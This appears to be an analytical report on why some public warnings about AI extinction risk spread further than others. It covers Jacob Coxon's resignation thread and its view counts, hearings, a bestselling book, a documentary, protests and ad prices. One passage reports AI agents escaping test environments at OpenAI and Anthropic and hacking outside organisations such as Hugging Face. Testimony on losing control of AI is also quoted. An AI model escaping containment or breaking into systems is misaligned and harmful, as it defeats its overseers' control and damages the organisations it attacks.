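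The view counter supports none of these versions, because it includes repeat views. It shows only that X displayed the post 169 million times. If the average account saw the post three times, those views would come from about 56 million accounts, and some of those users would not have read it.

| | Hinton | Leike | Sharma | Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | Google, May 2023 | OpenAI, May 2024 | Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic, 8 September 2026 |
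| **Position** | Pioneer of the field | Co-led research on controlling superhuman AI | Led a safeguards research team | Pretraining researcher |
| **Message** | Powerful AI may arrive much sooner than he had thought | OpenAI put products before safety | The world is in peril from AI and other crises | Two named companies are risking everyone's lives |
| **Channel** | Newspaper interview | X | Letter on X | Seven posts on X |
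| **Views** | No count | Lichtenberg: 6.1 million, reported 10 September 2026, date of count not given | Lichtenberg: about 1 million after 48 hours; The Deep Dive: over 7 million, date of count not given | Axios: over 115 million on 9 September; Newton: 159 million on 10 September; paddo: 169 million on 13 September |
| **News coverage** | Wide, and a reference point for years | Largely as a story about OpenAI's leadership | "A minor stir", in Newton's words | Newspapers and national television, for weeks |
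| **Political response** | A Senate hearing the same month, which had other causes | Nothing comparable to Coxon's | Nothing comparable to Coxon's | Statements from both American parties and from British politicians within about two days |

### Reactions to Coxon

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's team studying how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend (alignment science), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for superintelligence. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution". On 13 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. As paddo points out, Amodei agreed about the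 danger but not the remedy, since he had published an essay the day before that ruled out halting training.

Critics attacked both Coxon and his claim. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called the prediction of extinction "absolutely preposterous". Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argued that the AI industry itself had imposed the story on the public. Lambert (2026) took a middle position in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*. He considered complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but took AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks seriously and defended Coxon's sincerity.

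*The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces a reply in which the political scientist Ian Bremmer asked how Coxon could be so definite after "six weeks on the job". Coxon told Axios that he had spent four months at Anthropic. Paddo repeats that figure but also cites a report that Coxon joined in July, which would mean ten weeks at most. Coxon's own figure is the most direct evidence. A Fortune headline on the Associated Press story erred in the other direction, giving him three years at "the lab" when he had divided those years between two companies.

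Politicians responded within about 48 hours. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", a former British Treasury minister asked for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on "out-of-control" model development. Lichtenberg is probably right that no earlier resignation drew such a fast or bipartisan response.

But some of the activity that reporters mentioned alongside the post had other origins. Newton says that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence earlier that month, while Huamani says that Sanders promised on 9 September to introduce one soon. In either case, he had been working on it before Coxon resigned. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation on 10 September into a cyberattack by OpenAI's models. A set of statements can be credited to Coxon with most confidence. The writer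 Claire Berlinski, in a note attached to *What the Hell Happened This Week?* (Josh of Arc, 2026), predicted that this "minor social media brouhaha" would have no effect in Congress.

### From September to November

Attention on X lasted less than a week. Views on the second day were under 40% of the first day's, and the post gained only about 8 million more over the next day and a half. Osterhout's article of 15 September still shows the post at 169 million views, although he may have embedded it a day or two before publishing.

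News organisations covered the story for longer. CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) reported on Coxon's national television interview, and on 15 September Hamiel complained that the story "isn't dying". Nikitas's *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»* (2026) retold it for Greek readers on 19 September. On 5 October, almost four weeks after Coxon resigned, The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that he would testify to the City Council that day, alongside representatives of large AI companies.

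The wider argument was still going in late November. On the 23rd, the psychologist Steven Pinker published *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a long essay on the difference between AI safety and AI doom (Pinker, 2026). The essay is weak evidence that one resignation had a lasting effect, because by then Anthropic's share sale and the Center for AI Safety's statement against the company had given editors new reasons to cover the subject. The dated articles show only that interest had not vanished, and nobody can calculate how quickly it declined without weekly counts of articles or searches for October and November.

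### Why the warnings differed in reach

Some of the gap in reach may come from what Leike, Sharma and Coxon wrote. Leike complained about one company's priorities, and Sharma listed several crises and accused nobody in particular. Coxon said that two famous companies might get everyone killed within a few years, which an editor could put straight into a headline. Lichtenberg overstates the resemblance in calling Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, as does paddo in writing of the "same warning".

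The cause of a large gap can also be small. Suppose that each view of a post leads, through reposts and X's recommendations, to an average of $r$ further views. If the post starts with $N$ views and $r$ is below 1, the total is

$$N + Nr + Nr^2 + \dots = \frac{N}{1-r}$$

If each view leads to an average of $r$ more, a post that starts with 100,000 views ends with 1 million when $r$ is 0.9, 10 million when it is 0.99 and 100 million when it is 0.999. Real audiences are finite, so $r$ does not stay constant, but the example shows how a slightly clearer message or a slightly more anxious public could multiply the reach by ten or a hundred. Several of the proposed causes could therefore each have been necessary.

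**Endorsement by colleagues.** Paddo argues that the reach came from the replies, because the company had stayed silent after earlier resignations. Axios wrote that Hubinger's support made the warning "vastly more explosive". The timing is consistent with this. Hubinger replied about 83 minutes after Coxon's first post, according to the times encoded in X's post numbers. About six hours later, Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, was already reporting the two together.

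Hubinger's reply had 41 million views by 10 September, when Coxon's post had 159 million. Even if every view of the reply had led to a view of the original, about three quarters of Coxon's views would have come from elsewhere. Hubinger could also have brought the post more views through his influence on journalists. But he may have replied because the post was already spreading, and there are no hourly counts from that evening to show whether it was. Newton adds that Hubinger had been making similar statements for years, including in a 2022 talk, so his opinion was not enough to cause a sensation without a resignation.

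Lichtenberg's preferred explanation is that the public had turned against the AI industry. He cites polls in which a majority came to oppose data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey rejected rapid construction and 77% worried about electricity prices. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania had moved to pause or restrict building. When Hinton gave his warning in May 2023, there was no such backlash to help it spread.

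This helps to explain the difference between 2023 and 2026, but it explains much less of the difference between Sharma and Coxon, who were only seven months apart. Stewartson (2026) recalls in *AI could kill all humans!* that an investor's alarming post about AI progress, "Something Big Is Happening", passed 100 million views in February, the month Sharma resigned. Worrying posts about AI could evidently reach a very large audience before the polls had finished shifting. People who oppose a data centre because of their electricity bill also have no particular reason to share a post about extinction.

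Between Sharma's resignation and Coxon's, AI models broke into real computer systems. According to the timeline in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. One target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this at the end of July, and in August the public learned that it was worse than the first announcements had implied. About a week after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its own models had broken out of their test environments and compromised at least three organisations.

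Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which these incidents and new AI breakthroughs in mathematics had since dried out. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, also argues that the fear was new, not the message. The dates fit this explanation better than the data-centre one, because the incidents happened between the two Anthropic resignations. The incidents also made Coxon's claim that future systems could "hack anything" sound less like science fiction. But the July letter by employees of AI companies came after OpenAI's first disclosure and caused no comparable uproar, so the incidents can't have been enough on their own.

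**Forgone equity.** Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested (become his to keep), and he told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. Giving up money makes a warning more credible, but it doesn't explain the post's reach, because few of the people who shared it on the first day could have known about the shares. Axios first reported the detail when the post already had over 115 million views, more than two thirds of its eventual total. The sacrifice may have helped him in later interviews, though he still held shares in OpenAI, which he had also accused.

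The thread's reach was partly due to chance, because several events coincided. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread, by arrangement with Coxon. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day, and news was spreading of an OpenAI result on Navier–Stokes, a famous mathematics problem. Some critics saw a coordinated campaign. Lambert thinks the press preparation was ordinary and that nobody, including Coxon, expected a response on that scale. Newton, who writes about AI companies for a living, admits that the thread made little impression on him at first.

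The role of luck can't be measured from one case, because nobody can post the thread again on a quieter day. But if experienced observers couldn't tell this resignation from earlier ones even after reading it, campaigners are unlikely to predict the next success. The incidents and Hubinger's reply remain the best-supported specific causes, and general dislike of AI companies is a background cause.

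### Cascades

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe a process they call an *availability cascade*. People repeat a belief, and it comes to seem more plausible because others keep hearing it, even though the repetition adds no evidence. Lichtenberg emphasises that the belief may still be true, so a cascade is no reason to dismiss a warning, but the size of Coxon's audience does not prove that he was more right than Sharma or Hinton.

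In an *information cascade*, people copy others because they reasonably infer that the others know something. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each person has private evidence that is right 60% of the time. They announce their verdicts in turn, and the second person follows their own evidence if it conflicts with the first verdict. If the first two both say "true", a third whose own evidence points to "false" should still say "true", because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position, so a thousand endorsements contain no more information than the first two. If the claim is false, the first two will both be misled $0.4 \times 0.4 = 16\%$ of the time.

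Paddo prefers a third term, *preference cascade*, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz applied to the episode. In a preference cascade, people reveal what they already believed once others have made it safer to speak. The term would fit AI company staff who had kept quiet, and outsiders would learn something new from their statements about opinion inside the companies. It fits Hubinger badly because he had already spoken out.

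View counts don't show that the public went through any of these processes, because all three concern what people believe or say they believe. Osterhout's copy of the post has about 791,000 likes, or one for every 214 views. Critics also shared the post to ridicule it. Reposts don't reliably measure enthusiasm either. Coxon had 164,000, about one per thousand views, while Sharma had around 5,000 from his first million views, or five per thousand. Coxon's audience was far larger, but on these figures a view was less likely to lead to a repost.

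### Planning for a heavy tail

Coxon, Leike and Sharma together had about 176 million views, using the lower figure for Sharma, and 96% of them were Coxon's. The mean is 59 million, almost ten times the median of 6.1 million, which was Leike's count. If Sharma's true figure was 7 million, Coxon's share is still 93%.

Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* when extreme values are rare but far more common than a bell curve would allow. Adult height is not heavy-tailed, so adding the tallest person in a city to a sample barely changes the average. Views are different. A standard model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a post gets more than $x$ views is

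$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x_{\min}}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $x_{\min}$ is the smallest possible number of views and a lower $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. With a minimum of 1 million and an $\alpha$ of 1.1, both chosen for illustration, the mean is 11 million and the median only 1.9 million. About 93% of posts fall below the mean, and roughly one in 160 passes 100 million. If $\alpha$ is 1 or less, the mean is infinite: the average of the posts so far never settles down, because sooner or later a new one outweighs all the rest. Three resignations are far too few to estimate $\alpha$.

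In his headline, Nikitas counts nine scientists besides Coxon who resigned and issued warnings about AI, so one in ten reached Coxon's scale. If that were the true rate and the cases were independent, five more resignations would have a 41% chance of producing at least one such success. But one success in ten attempts is statistically compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 45%. The list also leaves out people who resigned with a warning that no journalist noticed, so one in ten is probably too high.

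A campaigner can more sensibly expect one to seven million views from the next resignation than 59 million, with a small and unknown chance of an enormous audience. Since X delivered 94% of Coxon's views in about two days, a campaigner would need a spokesperson and a specific request ready before such an event. Each further attempt also requires someone with inside knowledge who is willing to give up their job. Any comparison between the average resignation and the average advertisement depends almost entirely on whether Coxon is included, so it should be given both with and without him.

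## Hearings, books, films and protests as sources of coverage

Campaigners can't schedule another case like Coxon's, but they can choose when to release a book or hold a march, and legislators can choose when to hold a hearing. Less is recorded about these events than about Coxon's posts. The available figures are mostly crowd estimates, a bestseller rank and box-office receipts, which measure attendance and sales. Hardly any figures exist for how many people read the coverage or searched for the subject afterwards.

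### Hearings

On 16 May 2023 a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, alongside an IBM executive and Gary Marcus, a psychologist who often criticises the AI industry. The hearing was easy to write about. Altman ran the company behind ChatGPT and had never testified to Congress before, and he asked the senators to regulate his own industry through an agency that would license the most powerful models. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a recording of software imitating his voice and reading remarks that ChatGPT had written.

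The senators and witnesses came close to discussing extinction. Blumenthal reminded Altman that he had once said superhuman AI was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", but suggested that he might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman answered about jobs. Marcus then told the senators that he didn't think the effect on jobs was Altman's worst fear. When pressed, Altman said he feared that the industry could do significant harm to the world, which could mean extinction or many lesser harms. Anyone who watched the whole exchange would have learned that the head of OpenAI was worried, but not that he took extinction seriously enough to sign a statement about it two weeks later.

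Nobody can say how much attention the hearing drew or how long it lasted, because the hearing fell midway between Hinton's departure from Google and the Center for AI Safety's statement, and no published article counts separate it from the events around it. Searches for "AI extinction" don't show this either, since people who had just heard a discussion of licences and jobs had no particular reason to type "extinction".

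In the autumn of 2026, the coverage came before the hearings. Three days after Coxon resigned, BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) carried a Reuters report that more lawmakers were calling for regulation because of the warnings from inside Anthropic. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported plans for a bipartisan briefing on 16 September with Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. A private briefing may influence senators, but it produces no footage for television.

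The public hearing followed on 30 September, before a subcommittee chaired by Senator Hawley. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) gives the text of a five-minute talk by Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had been on Joe Rogan's podcast the day Coxon resigned. He put the chance that AI companies fully automate their own research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. He said humans would then be like the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, relying on the AIs to explain what was going on. He wanted the companies to disclose much more and to cut the share of their computing power used for AI research from about half to something like 10%.

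He called the companies' plan "a recipe for disaster" and feared that people might not notice a failure until it was too late, but he never used the word "extinction". A researcher searching for that word would probably miss much of the coverage of the hearing, which was plainly about losing control of AI. The only figures for his post are 146 likes and 30 comments, which reflect his newsletter readers' interest rather than the public's.

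The best documented hearing of 2026 took place five days later at the New York City Council. Gioino (2026) reports in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* that all 51 members sat together for the first time since 2022 to consider a package of AI bills. Coxon came voluntarily and said that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, which "could end in human extinction". The council had subpoenaed Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June over a Pentagon contract. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google also appeared before the council, and none could say how large the risk was.

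This hearing had almost everything an editor could want: official authority, rare subpoenas, and former employees contradicting their industry. Kokotajlo had already said in the Senate that the industry might think it had solved a problem when it had only applied "duct tape that will fall off later". When he said nearly the same thing in New York, the line made Fortune's headline, so a witness can reuse a good phrase, at least within a week and before a different audience. But only legislators can call a hearing, and these legislators were responding to a story that was already widely covered. Coxon's resignation accounts for part of the attention in New York, so counting that coverage as a separate success would give the hearing too much credit.

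### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The title publicises this thesis, because journalists repeat it whenever they name the book.

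The campaign for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* began months before its release. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares announced a concise book of about 60,000 words for a broad audience, from a professional publisher, and quoted praise from people who had received advance copies. In *Consider preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a MIRI employee who was not involved in the book's publicity urged members of an online forum to preorder it.

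Pre-orders matter because bestseller lists generally count them as sales in the week of publication. They reportedly stood at about 5,000 at one point. Spread over four months, that would be fewer than 300 a week, too few to put a book on a national list, but counted in a single week they can make a large difference. According to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, the book reached number 7 on The New York Times' combined print and e-book nonfiction list and number 8 in hardcover.

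A bestseller rank, like a point on Google Trends, is relative. It shows that the book outsold most other nonfiction that week, but the number of copies needed depends on what else is on sale. One reader commented that the book had few Amazon reviews for a bestseller and asked what the list meant. The reply was that bookshops take it into account when deciding what to stock. Part of the rank's value therefore comes from later sales and the right to print "New York Times bestseller" on the cover. The rank is weaker evidence that the book reached people who weren't already worried, because the pre-order drive was aimed at people who were.

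The book received broad coverage. Yudkowsky and colleagues offer reporters a media kit on its website and list fourteen outlets that mentioned it, including the BBC, CNN, The Atlantic, the retirees' organisation AARP and Steve Bannon's programme War Room. The list has no dates, doesn't distinguish long interviews from passing references, and mixes praise with ridicule. New Scientist's reviewer, for example, rejected the book's thesis outright. The New Yorker and The Guardian included the book among the best of 2025, and the publisher mentions this in its description of the book.

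There is no good measure of the book's effect on searches. The chart by Trippenbach and colleagues ends in September 2025, the month the book was published. Even with a longer series, the effect would be hard to isolate, because protesters had started hunger strikes outside two AI companies about two weeks before the launch, and the Future of Life Institute published its superintelligence statement five weeks after it.

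The interviews, at least, went on for a long time. In March 2026 Soares was the guest on the podcast episode *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). The producers' premise was that people had collectively moved on to using AI for work and children's parties, and that Soares hadn't. That impression has no data behind it, and the previous autumn's bestseller is some evidence against it. But the episode does suggest that a book may earn coverage after its launch by giving producers who want to discuss extinction an obvious person to invite. The authors can keep accepting such invitations for years, but they can launch the book only once, and writing another takes far longer than drafting an open letter.

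### *The AI Doc*

Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell made the documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* with producers who had worked on the Oscar-winning films *Everything Everywhere All at Once* and *Navalny*. It premiered at the Sundance festival on 27 January 2026. According to Screen Anarchy's *THE AI DOC* (2026), it then played at South by Southwest before Focus Features released it in cinemas on 27 March.

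Roher, who is about to become a father, interviews people about the world his child will grow up in. According to *The AI Doc*, Common Sense Media's guide for parents, his first interviewees expect a superintelligent AI to have no use for humans and to cause their extinction. More hopeful people follow. Yudkowsky, Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all appear. Access to the heads of the companies was probably the film's main attraction for journalists. Silverstein (2026), in *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*, begins his account of the premiere with Altman saying calmly that he isn't scared and is expecting a child in March, which drew something between a laugh and a gasp from the audience.

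A film that premieres at a festival is news more than once. Critics reviewed this one from Sundance, and again when it went on general release two months after Tallerico's (2026) *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*. Rotten Tomatoes' *The AI Doc* counts 89% of 53 critics' reviews as favourable, and Apple TV's *The AI Doc* counts 49 of 57, or 86%. The audience score of 87% comes from people who chose to see and rate the film, so it doesn't measure how the film would affect an indifferent viewer.

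Favourable reviews also don't mean that critics came away more worried. In reviews excerpted on Rotten Tomatoes, Rodrigo Perez expected the film to calm some fears slightly and strengthen the worst ones, while M.V. Moorhead thought it sought a middle course and ended in "a shrug". A viewer who agreed with Moorhead would have spent nearly two hours on the subject without becoming more concerned.

The film *The AI Doc* drew a small audience in American cinemas. The Numbers' *The AI Doc* puts its American box-office takings at $1,271,825, with 51% ($646,020) coming in the opening weekend. At an assumed $12 a ticket, the total represents about 106,000 people. Laemmle's *The AI Doc* shows that the run was also short, at two weeks in one of the chain's Los Angeles cinemas and a little over three in another. These figures leave out festivals, foreign cinemas and streaming, and more people may eventually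 see the film at home than in a cinema.

The comparison with Coxon's thread changes a good deal if the unit is minutes instead of views. If 106,000 people sat through all 104 minutes, they gave the film about 11 million minutes:

$$106{,}000 \times 104 \approx 11.0 \text{ million}$$

Coxon's 169 million views would add up to the same total if each lasted just under four seconds. That is a believable time to spend on a post while scrolling, so the film may have had about as much watching time as the most viewed resignation, even though its audience was negligible by the standards of X. The film's watching time was spread over far fewer people, and it surely reached fewer who had never thought about the subject. Whether longer viewing matters more than a larger audience depends on how much a viewer's later minutes are worth, which is unsettled.

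There are no published search or article counts for the weeks after the release. Another AI documentary, *Ghost in the Machine*, was at the same Sundance, and Screen Anarchy's critic paired the two films. A campaigner can't easily repeat the approach, because a documentary needs years of work and a distributor, and the heads of three rival AI companies may not agree to be interviewed for the next one.

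### Hunger strikes and marches

At the start of September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Michaël Trazzi began one outside Google DeepMind in London a few days later, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi stopped after about a week for medical reasons, while Reichstadter was still fasting after more than two weeks. These protests made news through the conflict between a few individuals and very rich companies rather than through their size. The risk to the strikers' health also gave reporters a reason to keep returning to the story.

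The political scientist LaGina Gause argues that legislators respond more to protests that require greater sacrifice from the protesters, and a hunger strike is among the most demanding forms of peaceful protest. The forum post *You should come to the AI protest* recommends her book, along with a collection edited by Marco Giugni on how hard it is to show that a movement caused the outcomes people credit it with.

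The group Stop The AI Race writes that the main demand of the London strike at Google DeepMind was for Hassabis to support a conditional pause, in which each company would stop if all the others did. It adds that he said at Davos in January 2026 that he would be open to one. The strike may have contributed, but he spoke four months later and had other reasons to take the question seriously. The book came out in the same month as the strikes, so the attention each drew can't be separated. Few campaigners would want to use this form of protest repeatedly.

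Stop AI, another San Francisco group, has relied on openly breaking the law by blocking the entrance to OpenAI's office. Arrests lead to court dates, which give reporters more to cover. In November 2025, while Altman was speaking onstage, an investigator for the public defender walked up to serve him with a subpoena for the protesters' trial. Reporters covered the interruption widely, but they can report on a subpoena without explaining why the protesters think AI is dangerous.

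Ordinary marches are the easiest of these events to repeat, and PauseAI, which wants an international halt to the development of the most advanced systems, has been holding them the longest. Its British director, Joseph Miller, told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that only two people, including him, came to the first British protest in 2023. That October the movement planned protests in seven places in six countries, and *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* advertised them as a record. PauseAI (2026) claimed the record again on 28 February 2026, with more than 300 people marching past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. *One year of PauseAI UK*, the organisers' own review, mentions coverage in MIT Technology Review and other outlets.

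The next London march, on 21 November, was bigger still. CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, from a newspaper in Caracas, reported about a thousand people, most of them young. Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, from the Turkish state news agency, reported "hundreds". Estimates for a San Francisco march in March also differ, with exchange4media's *‘Stop the AI Race’* (2026) reporting nearly 200 people and Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) reporting "dozens". Both descriptions could be accurate, but they would give readers quite different impressions of the crowd's size.

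Newspapers as far away as Caracas and Ankara reported on a march of a thousand people in London. Those reports don't show how many people read them, and nobody has published search data for the days after any of these marches. The marches also can't keep breaking attendance records indefinitely. Organisers can hold a march any Saturday, but "the largest ever" is news only if more people come than last time. After a march of a thousand, newspapers would cover a march of three hundred as a sign of decline, if they covered it at all.

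Marches can also result from coverage. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI UK within days, after the stories about AI agents hacking companies and the warnings from Anthropic staff. Miller said the group had grown steadily for three years until Coxon spoke, when "suddenly the message clicks". He saw this firsthand, but he has an interest in describing a breakthrough. Turnout rose from some 300 in February to about a thousand in November, which fits his account, though steady growth might have produced much of the increase anyway.

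Nothing similar happened at street protests in San Francisco. In July, hundreds of people had marched between the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, 2026, *Photos*). On 17 September, nine days after Coxon's resignation and with the story still in the news, a Stop the AI Race rally drew about two dozen (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). The rally was on a Thursday morning, when most people are at work, because the organisers had timed it for the last day of Dreamforce, a large technology conference.

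The date did help the march get press coverage. Barmann (2026) announced it two days ahead in *Tuesday Morning Topline*, a roundup that also included a wildfire and a strike at the opera, and a local television station covered it on the day. Two dozen people and a well-chosen date were enough for two local stories, which is a lot of coverage per protester but probably didn't draw much attention.

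Bigger crowds tend to need broader coalitions, which makes the message harder to control. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported that PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd at the February march that they had come over safety, ethics, labour, democracy and art, and did not agree on everything. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, which announces an American protest on 20 October, names eighteen partners, from the Women's March to a nurses' union. It quotes the warning that AI could kill all humans, but many of the partners exist for quite different purposes. Because it is an announcement, it doesn't show how many people walked out.

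On 5 December hundreds of people marched through London behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. According to Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, the organisers were Extinction Rebellion, the climate movement, and Pull The Plug, which had also helped to organise the February march. In *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, Pull The Plug gave misinformation, surveillance, copyright and the environmental damage from data centres as reasons to march, and did not mention human extinction. Yet almost every report of the march would turn up in an archive search for "AI" and "extinction", because the group that led it has "extinction" in its name.

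## What advertising buys and what press coverage costs

Press coverage of a march looks far cheaper than advertising because the organisers don't pay for the stories, although somebody still pays the organisers. Ad prices vary so much that it is hard to estimate the difference in cost even roughly. The main example of paid advertising is Protect What's Human, the 2026 campaign by the Future of Life Institute (FLI).

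### Protect What's Human

FLI launched the campaign on 9 February 2026 in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Hardin said it would spend up to $8 million, starting with a six- or seven-figure sum in each state. The $1.2 million that Cardinal & Pine reported for North Carolina is the only published figure for a single state. If FLI spent that much in all five states, the first round came to $6 million, but Maine has about an eighth of North Carolina's population and probably got less.

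FLI ran two one-minute ads. In "Hands", a narrator says that American hands built the country and that "the most important intelligence is human". In "Wisdom", the narrator asks whether the next generation will grow up with the teachers, friends and first dates that shaped their elders. Combs quotes the closing text as "Protect what's human, regulate AI." The lines reporters quoted are about work and childhood, and none mentions extinction. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's chief executive, was more alarming in an interview with Cardinal & Pine, where he spoke of risks to "the human race as a whole" and said there was a year or two left to get a handle on things.

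This makes the campaign an awkward test of whether advertising can spread concern about AI risk. FLI wanted to build support for regulation, and ads about jobs and children may be a good way to do it. But a viewer could agree with every word without learning that some experts think AI might kill everyone. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour set out the plans of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). They argue that vague dislike of AI is not enough and can do harm by leading to weak laws, and they count staff time spent on job losses as a failure. They would presumably put a low value on a minute of "Hands", even though they share FLI's fear of superintelligence.

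No one has published figures for how many people saw the ads, or polls of the five states taken before and after the campaign. Anyone who wants to know its reach has to estimate it from ad prices.

### Ad prices

Advertisers usually quote the price of a thousand impressions, or CPM. Miotti and colleagues put the YouTube average at roughly $9, with a range of about $3 to $23. Compete Everywhere, a firm that buys political ads, paid an average CPM of about $16 for video on Facebook and Instagram in 2025, according to its *Streaming & Digital price trends to know for 2026* (2026). Its campaigns paid between $12 and $65. Some of the cheaper ones were in quiet local races, and prices were higher in states with big contests, such as Virginia and New Jersey. All five of FLI's states elected a senator in 2026, so FLI competed with the candidates for ad space, though less in February than it would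 have in October.

At $9 per thousand impressions, $8 million buys about 890 million, or roughly 30 for each of the around 30 million residents of the five states. At $16 per thousand, it buys about 17 per resident, and at $65, about four. In North Carolina, which has 11 million residents, $1.2 million would buy about twelve impressions per resident at $9, seven at $16 and fewer than two at $65. Television prices would change these figures.

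The number of times each person sees an ad matters because people forget most ads they see once. Miotti and colleagues expect the average person to need at least 7 to 10 exposures to remember a message, a common rule of thumb in marketing. By that rule, FLI's North Carolina budget was about large enough at average online prices and far too small at the highest prices. Exposure also varies widely between people. A retired person who leaves the television on all day might see the ads fifty times, while a neighbour might never see them.

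The price per impression tends to rise as a campaign grows. Miotti and colleagues think that if ControlAI spent 30 times as much on ads, it would most likely get only 10 to 15 times as many impressions, and 4 times as many in the worst case. The average impression would then cost two to three times as much, or seven and a half times as much in the worst case. R&R Partners (2026), an advertising agency, recorded a smaller rise in a Colorado wildlife campaign. In one quarter it paid $177,497 for 20.4 million impressions, or $8.67 per thousand. In the next quarter it bought 92% more impressions, and the average price rose by $2 per thousand. The extra impressions therefore cost around $13 per thousand, about 50% more than the original ones, although a different mix of channels could explain part of the rise.

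Advertising has overheads as well. In its plan for a year with a $50 million budget, ControlAI would spend $16 million on ad space and employ about six people, at $100,000 to $200,000 each, to test and adjust the ads. Their salaries would add 4% to 8% to the cost of the ad space, and writing and filming the ads would add more.

Very cheap views deserve suspicion. For *Social Media Manipulation*, researchers at NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited centre, tested how easily people can buy engagement for sponsored posts. They got 206,234 views, 200 likes and 17,442 fake comments for €252, or about €1.20 per thousand views.

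### The costs of free coverage

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had more than 35 full-time staff in early 2026, and some of them work on getting press coverage. Its outreach page lists its work with journalists and its own social media accounts next to the ad campaign and a one-day assembly of more than 650 people in Washington, but doesn't give separate costs for them. FLI doesn't appear to have published what it spent on the pause letter, nor does the Center for AI Safety for the May 2023 statement or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

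An organisation's total funding is a poor measure of what its press coverage cost. According to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave FLI $665.8 million in 2021. A wiki is not the best source for this figure, and the gift shows only that FLI could afford to organise a letter two years later, not what the letter cost.

A rough estimate of what press coverage costs is better than counting it as free. If three employees who each cost $150,000 a year spend two months drafting a letter, recruiting signatories, checking names and answering reporters, their time costs $75,000. Some statements need much more preparation. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) describes how FLI's Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 came out of a secret conference at a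 New Orleans Marriott two months earlier. About 90 church leaders, trade unionists, academics and political activists attended. At an assumed $1,500 each, their travel and hotel rooms alone would have cost about $135,000.

Press officers cost money even in weeks when their work leads to no coverage. Miotti and colleagues credit ControlAI's outreach to journalists and other public figures with 22 media publications, including some in TIME and The Guardian, but don't say how much staff time this took. If two people worked on it for a year at $100,000 each, each article cost about $9,000, enough to buy a million YouTube impressions at the average price. An article in TIME might well be worth more than that.

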